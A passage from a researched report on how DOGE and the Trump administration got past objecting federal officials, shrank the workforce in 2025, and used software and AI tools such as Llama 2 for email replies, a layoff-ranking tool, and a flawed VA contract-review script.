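A firmer refusal came in June, when Andrew De Mello, the IRS's acting general counsel, declined to hand over the addresses of 7.3 million taxpayers, citing legal deficiencies in the request. He lost the post two days later, according to ProPublica. It also reported that the IRS was building a program to match immigration authorities' requests against tax records automatically. Once such a system is running, nobody has to approve each disclosure, so there may be nobody able to refuse one. But the program was a conventional database tool, and people still had to remove the objecting lawyer and order its construction. In August the IRS gave immigration authorities about 47,000 addresses, and in November a federal judge ruled that it had broken the law protecting taxpayers' information.

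Charles Borges, Social Security's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower disclosure in August alleging that DOGE staff had copied a database of more than 300 million people's personal details to a cloud server without independent security oversight. The disclosure included a July approval from the agency's chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, who wrote that the business need was "higher than the security risk" and accepted all the risks himself. The agency answered that the data was secure and that it knew of no breach. Borges left days later, writing that the agency's treatment of him had made his job impossible to do legally and ethically. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted in court that DOGE staff at the agency had shared data through an unapproved outside server. This was separate from the copy Borges described, but it supported his broader complaint about weak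 oversight.

| Who objected | What the objection was about | Who did the work instead | Delay | Role of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Lebryk, Treasury | Pausing aid payments, opening payment systems | Tom Krause, bureau staff and State Department reviewers | About a week | Matched payments to account codes |
| Danielle Sassoon and six other prosecutors | Dropping the Adams case | Bove, Bacon and Sullivan | Four days at most | None known |
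| Michelle King, Social Security | DOGE's access to records | Leland Dudek, a career official | Probably days, then 11 weeks of court restrictions | The dispute concerned databases |
| 21 technologists, former Digital Service | DOGE's use of systems and data | Remaining DOGE staff and recruits | None known | No known replacement |
| Melanie Krause, IRS | Reportedly, sharing addresses | Bessent signed; Shapley and Faulkender ran the agency | None known | Later matched names to tax records |
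| Charles Borges, Social Security | Copying data to a cloud server | Moghaddassi had already approved it | None, since the copy came first | Stored the copied data |

These officials were prominent, and most of their cases are documented in letters, sworn statements or reporters' accounts. There would probably be no comparable record if a chatbot had taken over the work of a junior analyst who used to raise awkward questions. The cases therefore can't rule out replacement by AI elsewhere in the government, but they do show that the administration didn't need AI to get past the officials whose objections mattered most.

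These cases also show the limits of job protection. Lebryk could have contested a dismissal, but he was never dismissed. An official can keep the right to a salary but lose the authority to refuse, especially in an acting post that the president can give to someone else.

### Replacing the lawyers

An official who doubts an order will usually ask a government lawyer about it, so a president who wants fewer objections can start with the lawyers. Russell Vought, who later became director of the White House budget office, complained in 2023 that lawyers in Trump's first term would "come in and say it's not legal, you can't do that". He was referring mainly to Trump's own appointees. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in February 2025 and said he didn't want lawyers who "attempt to be roadblocks". Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the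 Executive Branch* quotes both remarks and puts the number of lawyers in the executive branch at more than 20,000.

The president can't personally choose 20,000 lawyers, but a February 2025 order made his legal opinions and the attorney general's "controlling on all employees". No employee may present a contrary reading as the government's position without permission. A career official can still ask for a written opinion, but the answer may already be settled if the White House has announced its view. Executive Functions accepts that presidents have long had the final word on legal questions inside the executive branch, and that recent Supreme Court decisions support this. It objects that Trump's orders were taking effect without the detached legal review that earlier presidents had nearly always allowed.

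The administration also dismissed some career officials, including immigration judges, by citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution instead of following civil service procedure. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and decide deportation cases, so replacing one can directly change who stays in the country. Courts have not settled whether these dismissals are legal. In June 2026 a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). Federal appeals courts usually sit in panels of three and reserve full-court hearings for the most important cases. In October a judge in New York, Jesse Furman, ruled against the practice, writing that accepting the administration's theory would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Another judge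 has since let an immigration judge's case proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

### Willing people in acting posts

When a senior post falls vacant, federal law lets the president fill it temporarily from a fairly wide pool, including officials the Senate has confirmed for other jobs and senior employees of the same agency. Dudek became acting head of Social Security this way, without a confirmation hearing. At the Treasury, Bessent delegated the duties of Lebryk's job to Tom Krause, which required no formal acting appointment. Krause stayed until June 2025.

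The vacancies in these cases arose from the disputes, and the successors had already taken DOGE's side. Every administration fills vacancies with people it trusts, though, and a newly elected president could hardly govern through officials who opposed the program. The number of political appointees has also grown in Trump's second term, according to a Partnership for Public Service estimate reported by AIP, so more people can sign an order that a career official has declined to carry out.

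### Making senior career posts at-will

The most lasting change is Schedule Policy/Career, a class of career posts without job protection. Joe Biden revoked the 2020 version, Schedule F, in 2021 before it had much effect. After Trump revived the plan, it took 16 months to put into practice. OPM issued the final rule in February 2026, and it took effect on March 9. Only the president can move posts into the schedule, which Trump did by executive order on June 3. Agencies then had one week to reclassify the posts, according to Wagner (2026), in *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*.

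None of the officials who refused orders in early 2025 lost a job through this schedule, because it didn't yet apply to anyone. It matters for officials who receive disputed orders in the future.

The order covered about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions. Roughly 97% of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. Most of the lower-ranking positions were at the White House budget office. Appointees normally have to go through these employees to get something done, so converting a fairly small number of positions could affect many decisions.

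The White House justified the change by arguing that officials with major policy responsibilities could keep their jobs for years despite poor performance, misconduct or being "unwilling to advance Presidential policy", as Beitsch (2026) reported in *Trump formalizes move of career federal workers into 'at will' roles*. Supporters can also point out that the order affected far fewer people than OPM had estimated, and that nearly all of them hold senior posts.

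Unions answer that people will be afraid to report wrongdoing if they can be fired for it. The Economic Policy Institute notes that the rule lists "subversion of presidential directives" as one reason for removal. That would cover someone who quietly sabotages a lawful policy, but an appointee might also apply it to Lebryk, who considered the directive illegal and offered a lawful alternative. Under the rule, the agency makes that judgement, and the employee cannot appeal to the board.

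Critics also dispute that the order reaches only policymakers, since it includes epidemiologists and other scientists, as Vergano (2026) reported in *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists*. In July, more than 50 Democratic lawmakers demanded details about which posts the administration had moved, because it had published so little about them, according to Wagner (2026) in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*.

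Schedule Policy/Career kept expanding after June. In August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert, and an employee there described the effort as "moving relatively fast" (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). Other agencies had begun advertising vacancies as already in the schedule or planned for it (Wagner, 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). An agency that fills posts this way doesn't have to remove anyone's protection, because the new employee never has it.

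Unions and watchdog groups are challenging the schedule in court. In one suit, Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that the president is removing protections that Congress required. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists that case as ongoing. Furman's October ruling helps the plaintiffs only indirectly. He rejected the claim that the Constitution lets a president ignore the civil service law, but OPM relies on an exception within that law for posts of a policy-making character. The courts still have to decide how many career posts a president can place under that exception.

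## How the workforce shrank in 2025 and what software did in the process

Schedule Policy/Career came too late for anyone to lose a job under it in 2025. Agencies shrank that year because they stopped most hiring, paid people to resign, dismissed recent recruits and laid off several thousand others. In January 2026, 22 large agencies had a total of 2,012,614 civilian employees, 11.3% fewer than in December 2024, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The evidence for these cuts is much stronger than the evidence for news reports during the year suggesting that AI was being used to choose who would go or to watch for people who seemed disloyal.

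### The hiring freeze, the resignation offer and the dismissals

The hiring freeze began in January 2025, and by June 2026 the administration had extended it indefinitely. It exempted seasonal jobs and posts related to immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. Its effects varied widely between agencies. The Social Security Administration hired 91 people in a year when 8,146 left, while the Department of Homeland Security hired 25,728 and shrank by less than 1%.

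By a rough estimate, the hiring freeze accounts for about half of the federal workforce's net loss in 2025, and extra departures account for the rest. Federal agencies usually hire around 250,000 people a year, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, but they hired 122,598 between January 2025 and January 2026. The estimate assumes that in a normal year roughly as many people left as joined, since the workforce had been fairly stable before 2025. A freeze doesn't remove officials who might object to an order, but when one of them retires, nobody takes over the post.

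The deferred resignation program followed on January 28. Employees who agreed to resign or retire by September 30 could stop working and keep their salary and benefits until then. OPM announced it in an email with the subject line "Fork in the Road", which Musk had used in a 2022 message to Twitter's staff, as Burleigh reported in *2 million government employees received an email* (2025). To accept, an employee only had to reply with the word "resign". About 75,000 people took this first offer, and several agencies, including the Defense and Agriculture departments, later ran their own versions.

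Kupor, who became OPM's director in July, explained the program in an interview with Axios, *Trump's OPM director* (2025). He said employment law had made it "very difficult to do targeted reductions in workforce", so Musk's team had to come up with something else. Job protection had kept the administration from easily picking which career officials would leave, so it paid volunteers to go.

Probationary employees, who are in their first year or two of a job and include some new supervisors, had no such protection. OPM told agencies to identify the ones they should not keep, and GAO counted 6,697 such dismissals over the year. Two federal courts ordered about 20 agencies to take people back, but higher courts suspended both orders. One of the lawsuits failed in September 2025 because the states that brought it lacked standing. In the other, a federal judge in California ruled that month that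 OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to dismiss their probationary employees, and the government appealed. OPM had revised its instructions during the litigation to say that they were not a direction, according to FedScoop's *OPM's Scott Kupor*.

The ruling matters here because the decision belonged by law to each agency, where managers knew the employees and could have objected to firing them. GAO's count understates how many people received a dismissal notice at some point. Brookings identified 26,511 occasions when the administration abruptly fired people and then rehired them, sometimes under court order, according to Axios' *Charted*.

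Formal layoffs were less common than the publicity suggested. The 22 agencies laid off 6,331 people through reductions in force, nearly all of them at the departments of Education, State, and Health and Human Services. The Partnership for Public Service counted 10,436 across the government. Much of the difference probably comes from USAID, which sent GAO no data and shrank from 4,895 employees to 258. Even the lower figure is far more than in any of the previous ten fiscal years, when agencies never laid off more than 300 people in a year.

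Courts interrupted the layoffs too. A federal district court in California paused large layoffs at about 20 agencies until the Supreme Court suspended the order. The administration started another round during the government shutdown in October, and the same court stopped it. Congress then canceled every layoff notice agencies had issued between October 1 and November 12, and barred new layoffs until the end of January 2026.

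In Statecraft's *99.8% of Federal Employees Get Good Performance Reviews. Why?*, a December 2025 interview, Kupor maintained that almost all of the employment lawsuits had ended in the administration's favor, and that the shutdown layoffs were the only ones a court had halted for good. He left out the September ruling against OPM, although the appeal was still pending. He also said that more people had accepted resignation offers while the cases dragged on, so many agencies no longer needed their planned layoffs. If he is right, the court orders saved fewer jobs than they seemed to, because some of the people they protected from layoffs resigned instead.

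### Reconciling the totals

In December 2025 OPM announced that about 317,000 employees would leave the government that year and that agencies had hired only 68,000. GAO later reported far more departures and hires, but OPM and GAO agree almost exactly on how much the workforce shrank.

| Count | Departures | Hires | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM's projection for 2025 | about 317,000 | about 68,000 | about 249,000 |
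| GAO, 22 agencies, to January 2026 | 377,722 | 127,360 | 250,362 |
| Partnership for Public Service, from OPM's database | 386,826 | 122,598 | 264,228 |

GAO counted about 60,000 more departures than OPM and about 60,000 more hires, most likely because it included temporary staff. Someone hired for a summer job in May who leaves in September counts as both a hire and a departure, so the net change stays the same. GAO's departures also include transfers between agencies, but these can explain little of the gap, because transfers, deaths and other miscellaneous exits totaled only 11,252.

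This remains an inference because OPM's announcement did not define its categories, but OPM's database supports it. The Partnership for Public Service analyzed the records OPM published in 2026 and found gross figures close to GAO's. The Partnership's net loss figure for the workforce is somewhat larger, partly because it could include USAID and the Small Business Administration, which had not answered GAO.

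GAO reported that headcount fell by nearly 256,000. That is about 5,600 more than departures minus hires, because some people moved between paid and unpaid status without leaving their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found 271,000 fewer federal employees in November than at the start of the year, which it reported as a drop of about 9%. Its base is larger because it includes the Postal Service.

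These statistics count people as employed until they leave the payroll, which for many was months after they stopped working. About 162,000 people left the payroll in October, most of them through the resignation offer, and many had been on paid leave since the spring. An official who accepted the offer in February was still a federal employee in August but was no longer at work to receive an improper order.

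### How people left, and how freely

GAO sorted the departures from the 22 agencies by the personnel codes that agencies enter when someone goes.

| Route | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other retirements and resignations | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Other terminations, including expired temporary appointments | 39,848 | 10.5% |
| Early retirement because of a layoff or reorganization | 10,243 | 2.7% |
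| Dismissal during probation | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Reduction in force | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Resignation or retirement in place of a dismissal or demotion | 2,235 | 0.6% |
| Deaths, transfers and others | 11,252 | 3.0% |

Most of the 39,848 people in the third row were probably not fired but were temporary workers whose appointments had run out, since agencies seldom dismiss established employees for poor performance or misconduct.

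Agencies had approved about 144,000 people for deferred resignation by the end of June, more than the number who eventually left that way. Some changed their minds, and some left under another program such as early retirement. Agencies also withdrew approval for some people they needed to keep. OPM gives a higher total of about 154,000.

In December, Kupor posted an OPM breakdown that counted about 24,000 involuntary departures, including 17,000 layoffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). OPM described another 129,000 departures as routine attrition. The layoff figure is well above both later counts, which deserve more weight because they rest on records of people who had actually left. OPM therefore seems to have overstated the number of layoffs.

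Kupor used these numbers to dispute that the administration had fired many people. An OPM spokesperson told Axios that the resignation program was "fully voluntary, full stop", and that it let people leave with dignity and generous benefits. Nobody had to reply to the email, and eight months of paid leave is more than most laid-off workers get. People who already planned to retire in 2025 gave up little by accepting.

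Others had less of a free choice. Employees told Axios that they feared being fired or laid off later and felt they had few alternatives. They had reason to, because the administration was openly planning large layoffs and had ordered staff back to the office. Whether a resignation is voluntary depends partly on what the person expects to happen if they refuse, and in February 2025 nobody knew what would happen. The layoffs turned out to be small, so many people who resigned to avoid one would probably have kept their jobs, although the administration might have laid off more people if they had all stayed.

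### Whether the offer drew out objectors

A program that pays dissatisfied people to leave could remove objectors without anyone identifying them. The Fork email could have had this effect because it presented the offer as a way out for people who did not want to work under the new conditions, which included an expectation that staff be "loyal". Kupor guessed that those who accepted had concluded, "This is different from what I signed up for," and he considered this a perfectly good reason to go. Axios reported that some employees had resigned in protest over policy.

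It's therefore plausible that people who disagreed with the administration accepted more often than those who agreed, but nobody has measured this. Personnel codes record how someone left, not why, and many who accepted were near retirement, lived too far from an office or were simply worried. Disagreement with a policy is also a poor predictor of who would refuse an unlawful order, as Danielle Sassoon's refusal in the Adams case showed.

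The deferred resignation offer may have mattered more for how objectors left. The prosecutors in the Adams case wrote letters that a judge later used, but someone who accepted the offer, as Melanie Krause did at the IRS, could go on leave without giving a reason.

The losses by agency show the administration's priorities more clearly than anything about individual employees. The Education Department, which Trump wanted to close, lost 45.6% of its staff. The Department of Housing and Urban Development lost 30.5% and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 23.7%, while Homeland Security, which carries out deportations, stayed almost the same size. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argues that nearly every tool the government has for shrinking its workforce suffers from adverse selection, meaning that the wrong people tend to leave. The center was concerned about the government's ability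 to do its work, and its argument applies whether or not those people would have objected to anything.

In Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workers Should Be Fireable At-Will, HR Chief Says*, Kupor called it "totally reasonable" not to keep staff who try to thwart an elected president's goals. But the resignation offer was equally open to officials who stalled lawful policies and those who would have insisted on a legal opinion.

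### Llama 2 and the replies to the Fork email

By January 24, four days after the new leadership arrived, OPM had an improvised system for emailing the entire workforce and reading the replies, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025). Someone exported a file of names and addresses from the government's personnel database and emailed it to a technical expert, who loaded it into a program on a single workstation. Scripts on that machine sent the messages and analyzed the replies.

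The auditors found that senior managers had overridden OPM's security and privacy controls to get the system running quickly. Two internal boards normally review such changes before they take effect. Neither got to evaluate this one or raise concerns, because the chief information officer and the acting director approved it themselves. AI played no part in bypassing the boards. OPM replied that the boards can only give advice, that emailing all staff would be routine almost anywhere else, and that technology should not be "captive to inflexible bureaucratic processes". The auditors were not persuaded. OPM had decided to shut the system down in August.

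DOGE staff at OPM used Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023 for anyone to download, to classify replies to the Fork email and work out how many people had accepted. Wired reported this in May 2025 from records it had seen, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*. The model seems to have run on a local machine, so it probably didn't send employees' messages over the internet.

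This modest use of a language model is the best-documented one on federal staff in early 2025. A simple search for "resign" would have found most acceptances. A language model helps with replies that such a search would misclassify, such as one that uses the word while refusing the offer or asking a question about it. The employee had already made the decision, and an agency still had to approve it. An error could have caused someone real trouble, but according to the records, the model counted resignations and was not used to decide who should resign.

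### The "five things" replies

The reports about the next mass email were more alarming. On Saturday, February 22, OPM asked employees to reply by the end of Monday with about five bullet points on what they had accomplished the previous week. Musk had announced a few hours earlier that he would treat a failure to reply as a resignation, though the email contained no such threat.

On the day of the deadline, three people with knowledge of the system told NBC News that a language model would use the answers to determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical" (NBC Bay Area, *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*). They said this was why OPM had told employees not to send links or attachments. If the plan had gone ahead as they described, a model would have judged the value of people's jobs from a few lines of text, which would have been much closer to what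 critics feared.

An investor suggested that language models would read the replies. Musk responded early on Monday that they were not needed, because the email was "basically a check to see if the employee had a pulse" and could answer a message, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk makes an admission about the productivity email*. His denial doesn't prove much by itself, since he had an obvious interest in playing down the exercise once it had met resistance.

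That resistance came largely from Trump's own appointees. Kash Patel, the new director of the FBI, told his staff to pause any responses, and the Defense and State departments told their employees not to reply. OPM then told agencies that answering was voluntary and that not answering did not count as a resignation. Musk responded that people who failed to reply a second time would lose their jobs. The same day, OPM's acting director issued a memo, *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?* (Ezell, 2025), telling agencies to review the answers and consider what to do about employees who had not replied. He left any action to each agency's leaders.

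OPM kept changing its position on whether people had to answer. Its original privacy assessment for the email system described replies as "explicitly voluntary". During a lawsuit over the system, OPM replaced this with a warning that the consequences of not replying would vary by email, as FedScoop reported in *OPM quietly swapped out privacy assessment for governmentwide email system*.

The fullest official answer about AI came in July, when FedScoop asked Kupor whether OPM had used it on the replies. "I would say very light," he said, adding that there was "probably some summarization activity" but that he wasn't sure of any deep analysis. OPM had forwarded the replies to agencies that wanted them. Kupor's account is secondhand, because in February he was awaiting confirmation and could not enter the building, but it goes further than Musk's. AI was therefore probably used on the replies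 to some extent, but nothing public confirms that a model ever rated anyone's job.

The replies would have been a poor basis for such a rating anyway. Employees could not mention classified work, EPA managers sent their staff model answers to copy, and the health department warned employees that hostile foreign governments might read their replies. The inspector general found that OPM had no procedures for protecting sensitive information in the replies and could not tell whether it had received any.

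A summary could still affect an employee's career if a manager read it when deciding on layoffs. DOGE staff said the replies might be kept and used as data points when agencies considered individuals for layoffs, according to Straight Arrow News' *White House ends Musk, DOGE demand that federal workers justify their jobs*. No record has emerged of an agency using them this way. The Pentagon, which moved the weekly lists to its own supervisors in March and stopped them in May, said it knew of no employee disciplined over them. OPM ended its part in August, when Kupor said managers had other ways to know what their staff were doing.

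### AutoRIF and the order of layoffs

Software plays a more direct part in a formal layoff. AutoRIF, a decades-old Pentagon program little used in recent years, works out who keeps a job when an agency cuts positions. At most agencies, human resources staff still did this by hand in spreadsheets, according to The Independent's *DOGE plans to roll out new software to speed up job cuts*. In spring 2025, developers at OPM, under DOGE's direction, turned the program into a website and renamed it the Workforce Reshaping Tool. Reuters relied on anonymous sources for this, but OPM later documented the tool itself.

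OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Workforce Reshaping Tool (WRT)* (2025) describes how the tool works. A human resources specialist uploads personnel records for employees in the part of the agency facing cuts. The tool applies "a fixed set of business rules" taken from the federal layoff regulation and produces a retention register, which ranks people in similar jobs by their right to stay. If an agency abolishes three of ten such jobs, the three people at the bottom lose theirs. Some of them can then take another post from someone with lower standing, and the tool processes those rounds too.

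OPM states that the tool does not use AI. Two specialists who enter the same file should get the same register, and an employee who disputes the result can check it against the regulation, neither of which a language model guarantees. The data also stay in the user's web browser, so OPM does not build a central list of people other agencies are laying off.

The sensitive decision comes earlier, when someone chooses which jobs to abolish and where to draw the boundary around them. An appointee who wanted to be rid of a troublesome legal office would abolish it, and the ranking hardly matters if everyone there has to go. Nick Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Reuters that the tool would let agencies remove "a massive number of federal employees" if it worked. The tool could make layoffs faster. A slow manual process gives unions and courts time to act and specialists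 more chances to notice mistakes, although OPM does encourage agencies to run the calculation more than once.

It also came too late to explain most of the year's layoffs. OPM completed the privacy assessment on April 30, after the Education Department had announced its layoffs in March and the health department had sent its notices in early April. The tool could have been available by July, when the State Department made its layoffs, but OPM's assessment does not list the agencies that used it.

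### Reported monitoring at the EPA

The most serious allegation about AI and federal staff is also the least certain. According to two people who spoke to Reuters in April 2025, Trump appointees at the EPA had warned managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor communication software, including Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third person said, "We have been told they are looking for anti-Trump or anti-Musk language." Reuters could not independently confirm that anyone was using the AI (*Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say*, 2025).

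All three sources described what officials had said, and none claimed to have seen the system or its output. Common Dreams reported that the Guardian had a similar account from an employee whose managers had passed on the warning at a staff meeting. This makes it more likely that officials gave the warning, but it adds little evidence of the monitoring itself, because the managers may have been repeating what the same appointees had said.

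According to Common Dreams, the EPA said that it was not using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE", but it did not directly address whether it was using AI to watch its employees.

Records could settle the question. The watchdog group American Oversight asked the EPA and DOGE for documents within days of the Reuters report. Almost a year later, PEER (2026), an organization that represents environmental officials, requested keyword lists, the agency's Teams settings and any reports that scored employees on "agency alignment". PEER said the EPA had described its interest in AI as mainly about administrative efficiency, but had still not explained in detail how it set up its AI systems or whether it used them in personnel decisions.

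Such monitoring would be technically easy, since a language model can label thousands of messages as hostile or friendly in a few minutes. Federal employees also have little privacy on government accounts. The law does limit how agencies can use the results. In *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (Ivanova, 2025), employment lawyer Sarah Block said that agencies may always have been able to read staff email but generally hadn't, and that penalizing someone for partisan reasons is a prohibited personnel practice. The warning alone could have made EPA staff more careful about putting objections in writing.

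### Whether AI decided any dismissal

There is no documented case from 2025 in which an AI system decided that a federal employee should lose a job. The government had little need for AI to make those decisions. Agencies singled out probationary employees because they were easy to dismiss, and could use a payroll database to list them. In formal layoffs, officials chose which offices to cut, and regulations determined how employees in those offices were ranked.

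The closest case to a dismissal over the mass emails is that of Grace Jones, a Navy veteran who had recently started a civilian job with the Navy. Jones turned her five bullet points into a limerick. She wrote in an opinion article that the Navy then fired her for poor conduct and that her termination letter gave the limerick as the only evidence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Drops Weekly 'Five Things' Email Requirement*. She said she had "dissented in the most minor of ways". If her account is accurate, the email exposed a dissenter, but nothing in her account suggests that software flagged the poem. Pentagon supervisors were collecting the lists by then, and any of them would have noticed a limerick without software.

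The lack of a documented case is weaker evidence about some of these tools than about others. OPM published the rules behind its layoff software, and GAO has counted the people who left. But whoever summarized the "five things" replies has not released the prompts or the summaries, so a model could have influenced a manager's opinion of an employee without any record of it in the employee's file.

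AI was also not ready to take over the work of the people who left. In September 2025, Kupor told Axios it was too early to know whether AI would lead to fewer federal workers. "We're still crawling," he said, "just getting ChatGPT on government laptops." GAO had found in an earlier count that about 134,000 people had already left the major agencies by the end of June, and another 144,000 had approval to go.

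## AI reviews of contracts and grants, February 2025 to the 2026 court ruling

The evidence that AI helped cut contracts and grants is much stronger than the evidence that it helped cut staff. For the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the National Endowment for the Humanities, the prompts and many of the models' answers are public. At each agency, a DOGE employee who knew little about the agency's work wrote the prompt.

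On February 26, 2025, Trump ordered each agency head to review the agency's contracts and grants with the leader of its DOGE team. The agency head was then to cancel or change them, where appropriate and lawful, to cut spending or advance the administration's policies. Agencies had to start at once and finish within 30 days. The agency head kept the legal power to cancel contracts and grants, as under the order that created DOGE.

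### The contract script at Veterans Affairs

The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and relies on private companies for much of the work that supports them. Sahil Lavingia, the software engineer DOGE sent there, put the number of contracts at 90,000, while the department says 76,000. Reviewing 90,000 in the 30 days allowed would have meant reviewing 3,000 a day, and Lavingia started on March 17, with 11 days left. He told ProPublica (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, that the job was impossible "unless you write some code. But even then it's not really possible."

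Lavingia had founded a small e-commerce company, Gumroad, which nearly collapsed in 2015. He laid off 75% of its staff and, as he wrote on his blog, kept it going by "replacing every manual process with an automated one". He had no experience of health care or government and no formal training in AI. He finished the first version of his script on his second day at the VA, using AI to write some of the code, and spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analyzing them.

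The script sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice, according to ProPublica, which obtained the code and published the prompt with experts' comments. On the first pass, the model extracted basic facts such as the contract number and total value. On the second, it determined whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Both times it received only the first 10,000 characters, a few pages that often contained little more than a summary. Other OpenAI models could process more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for.

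In the prompt, Lavingia ranked contracts by distance from the patient. He told the model to leave alone Level 0, which was direct patient care such as bedside nursing, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool 'Munching' Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025). Level 1 included consultants whose work VA employees could not take over. He told the model to mark a contract as munchable if it was "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care, supported diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), or covered work that VA staff could easily do themselves. He also listed various "soft services" as candidates for cancellation.

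He left many of these terms undefined, including DEI and "core medical/benefits". He asked the model to consider whether prices were reasonable but gave it no prices to compare. He also didn't tell it how the VA works or which contracts federal law requires. The model marked internet service for VA offices as munchable because staff could probably provide it and it was too far from clinical care. It also flagged a core part of the VA's purchasing system.

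In one case the model found none of the basic facts about a contract and filled every field with "not found". It still marked the contract as "munchable", on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. A cautious reviewer who knew this little would have asked someone or left the contract alone.

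The model also wrongly valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or roughly $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases already hold the correct values, so Lavingia did not need a model to find them. He acknowledged the errors and said VA staff later corrected them.

The script's tendency to recommend cancellation came partly from the people using it. Lavingia thought he had probably written one part of the prompt after a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that every clarification based on a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged by mistake.

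### Who canceled the VA's contracts

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and by June 2025 VA officials said they had canceled nearly 600. The script may not have picked all of those, because DOGE had already been choosing VA contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived. ProPublica could confirm only about two dozen contracts that the script had flagged and the VA had then canceled. These included one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research and another for analyzing blood samples.

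The true overlap may be much larger, because the VA had not released an accurate list of cancellations. But two dozen matches are weak evidence, because if the VA had canceled 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 of them would have been among the 2,000 that the script flagged.

Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top and the others below, and that nobody canceled a contract "without human review". He also said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review of contracts a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He said the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

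The numbers partly support them. At least 1,400 flagged contracts were still in place in June, so the VA was not simply canceling everything the model flagged, although some of those may still have been awaiting a decision. It is harder to tell how good the human review was. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions.

Employees also had little opportunity to defend a contract. A VA email told staff who objected to a cancellation to send a justification up the chain of command. They had to explain in one sentence of no more than 255 characters, or about 40 words, why the contract was essential to the department's legal duties or to health care. One employee recalled having only a few hours to respond.

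The email predates Lavingia's script, so officials' limit on what their own experts could say was not a result of using AI. It is unclear whether the same limit applied to the contracts that the script later flagged.

The script did take over the first sorting of contracts, which contracting staff would otherwise have done or the VA would have had to skip. A contract near the top of the list needed someone to defend it, while one further down probably did not. The model was badly suited to the task. It flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA employees could do, but the department was under a hiring freeze and aimed to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 staff. Anyone who managed these contracts could have pointed out the problem in March, and Lavingia conceded it when ProPublica asked him.

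Some hospital staff objected in internal emails, warning about the loss of contracts to maintain cancer registries, which collect information on patients' treatment. ProPublica reported that DOGE had marked one of these contracts "for immediate termination". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. They wrote that a list the department sent Congress in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

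Lavingia had published a version of the script in late March, with Musk's approval, so that other people could use and improve it. DOGE dismissed him in May after he spoke to a magazine about his work. The VA would not say whether it would keep using the tool.

At the VA, a model's output partly replaced expert judgement at the start of the process, and employees may have restored some of that judgement later. Determining how much they restored would require records of what the reviewers read and how often they overruled the list.

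### How the humanities endowment rated its own grants

The record is far more complete for the National Endowment for the Humanities, a small agency that has funded scholars, museums and libraries since 1965. In early April 2025 it canceled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, and the recipients sued. The fullest account is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), in which the judge who decided the case drew on emails, spreadsheets and sworn depositions.

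Outside experts normally assess each application first. The endowment's staff then make a recommendation, and a council that includes 26 private citizens advises the chair, who decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official there, testified that chairs had followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. He could remember only a couple of grants being canceled in about two decades, and in those cases the recipients had broken the grant terms.

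In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end funding for DEI, environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. The endowment's staff then rated every grant since January 2021 by its connection to these subjects, as low, medium, high or "not applicable". Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman and general counsel, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination. The staff were therefore carrying out the president's policy, but they distinguished strong connections from weak ones and marked some grants as having none.

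Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the endowment's leaders on March 12. Both were political appointees in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

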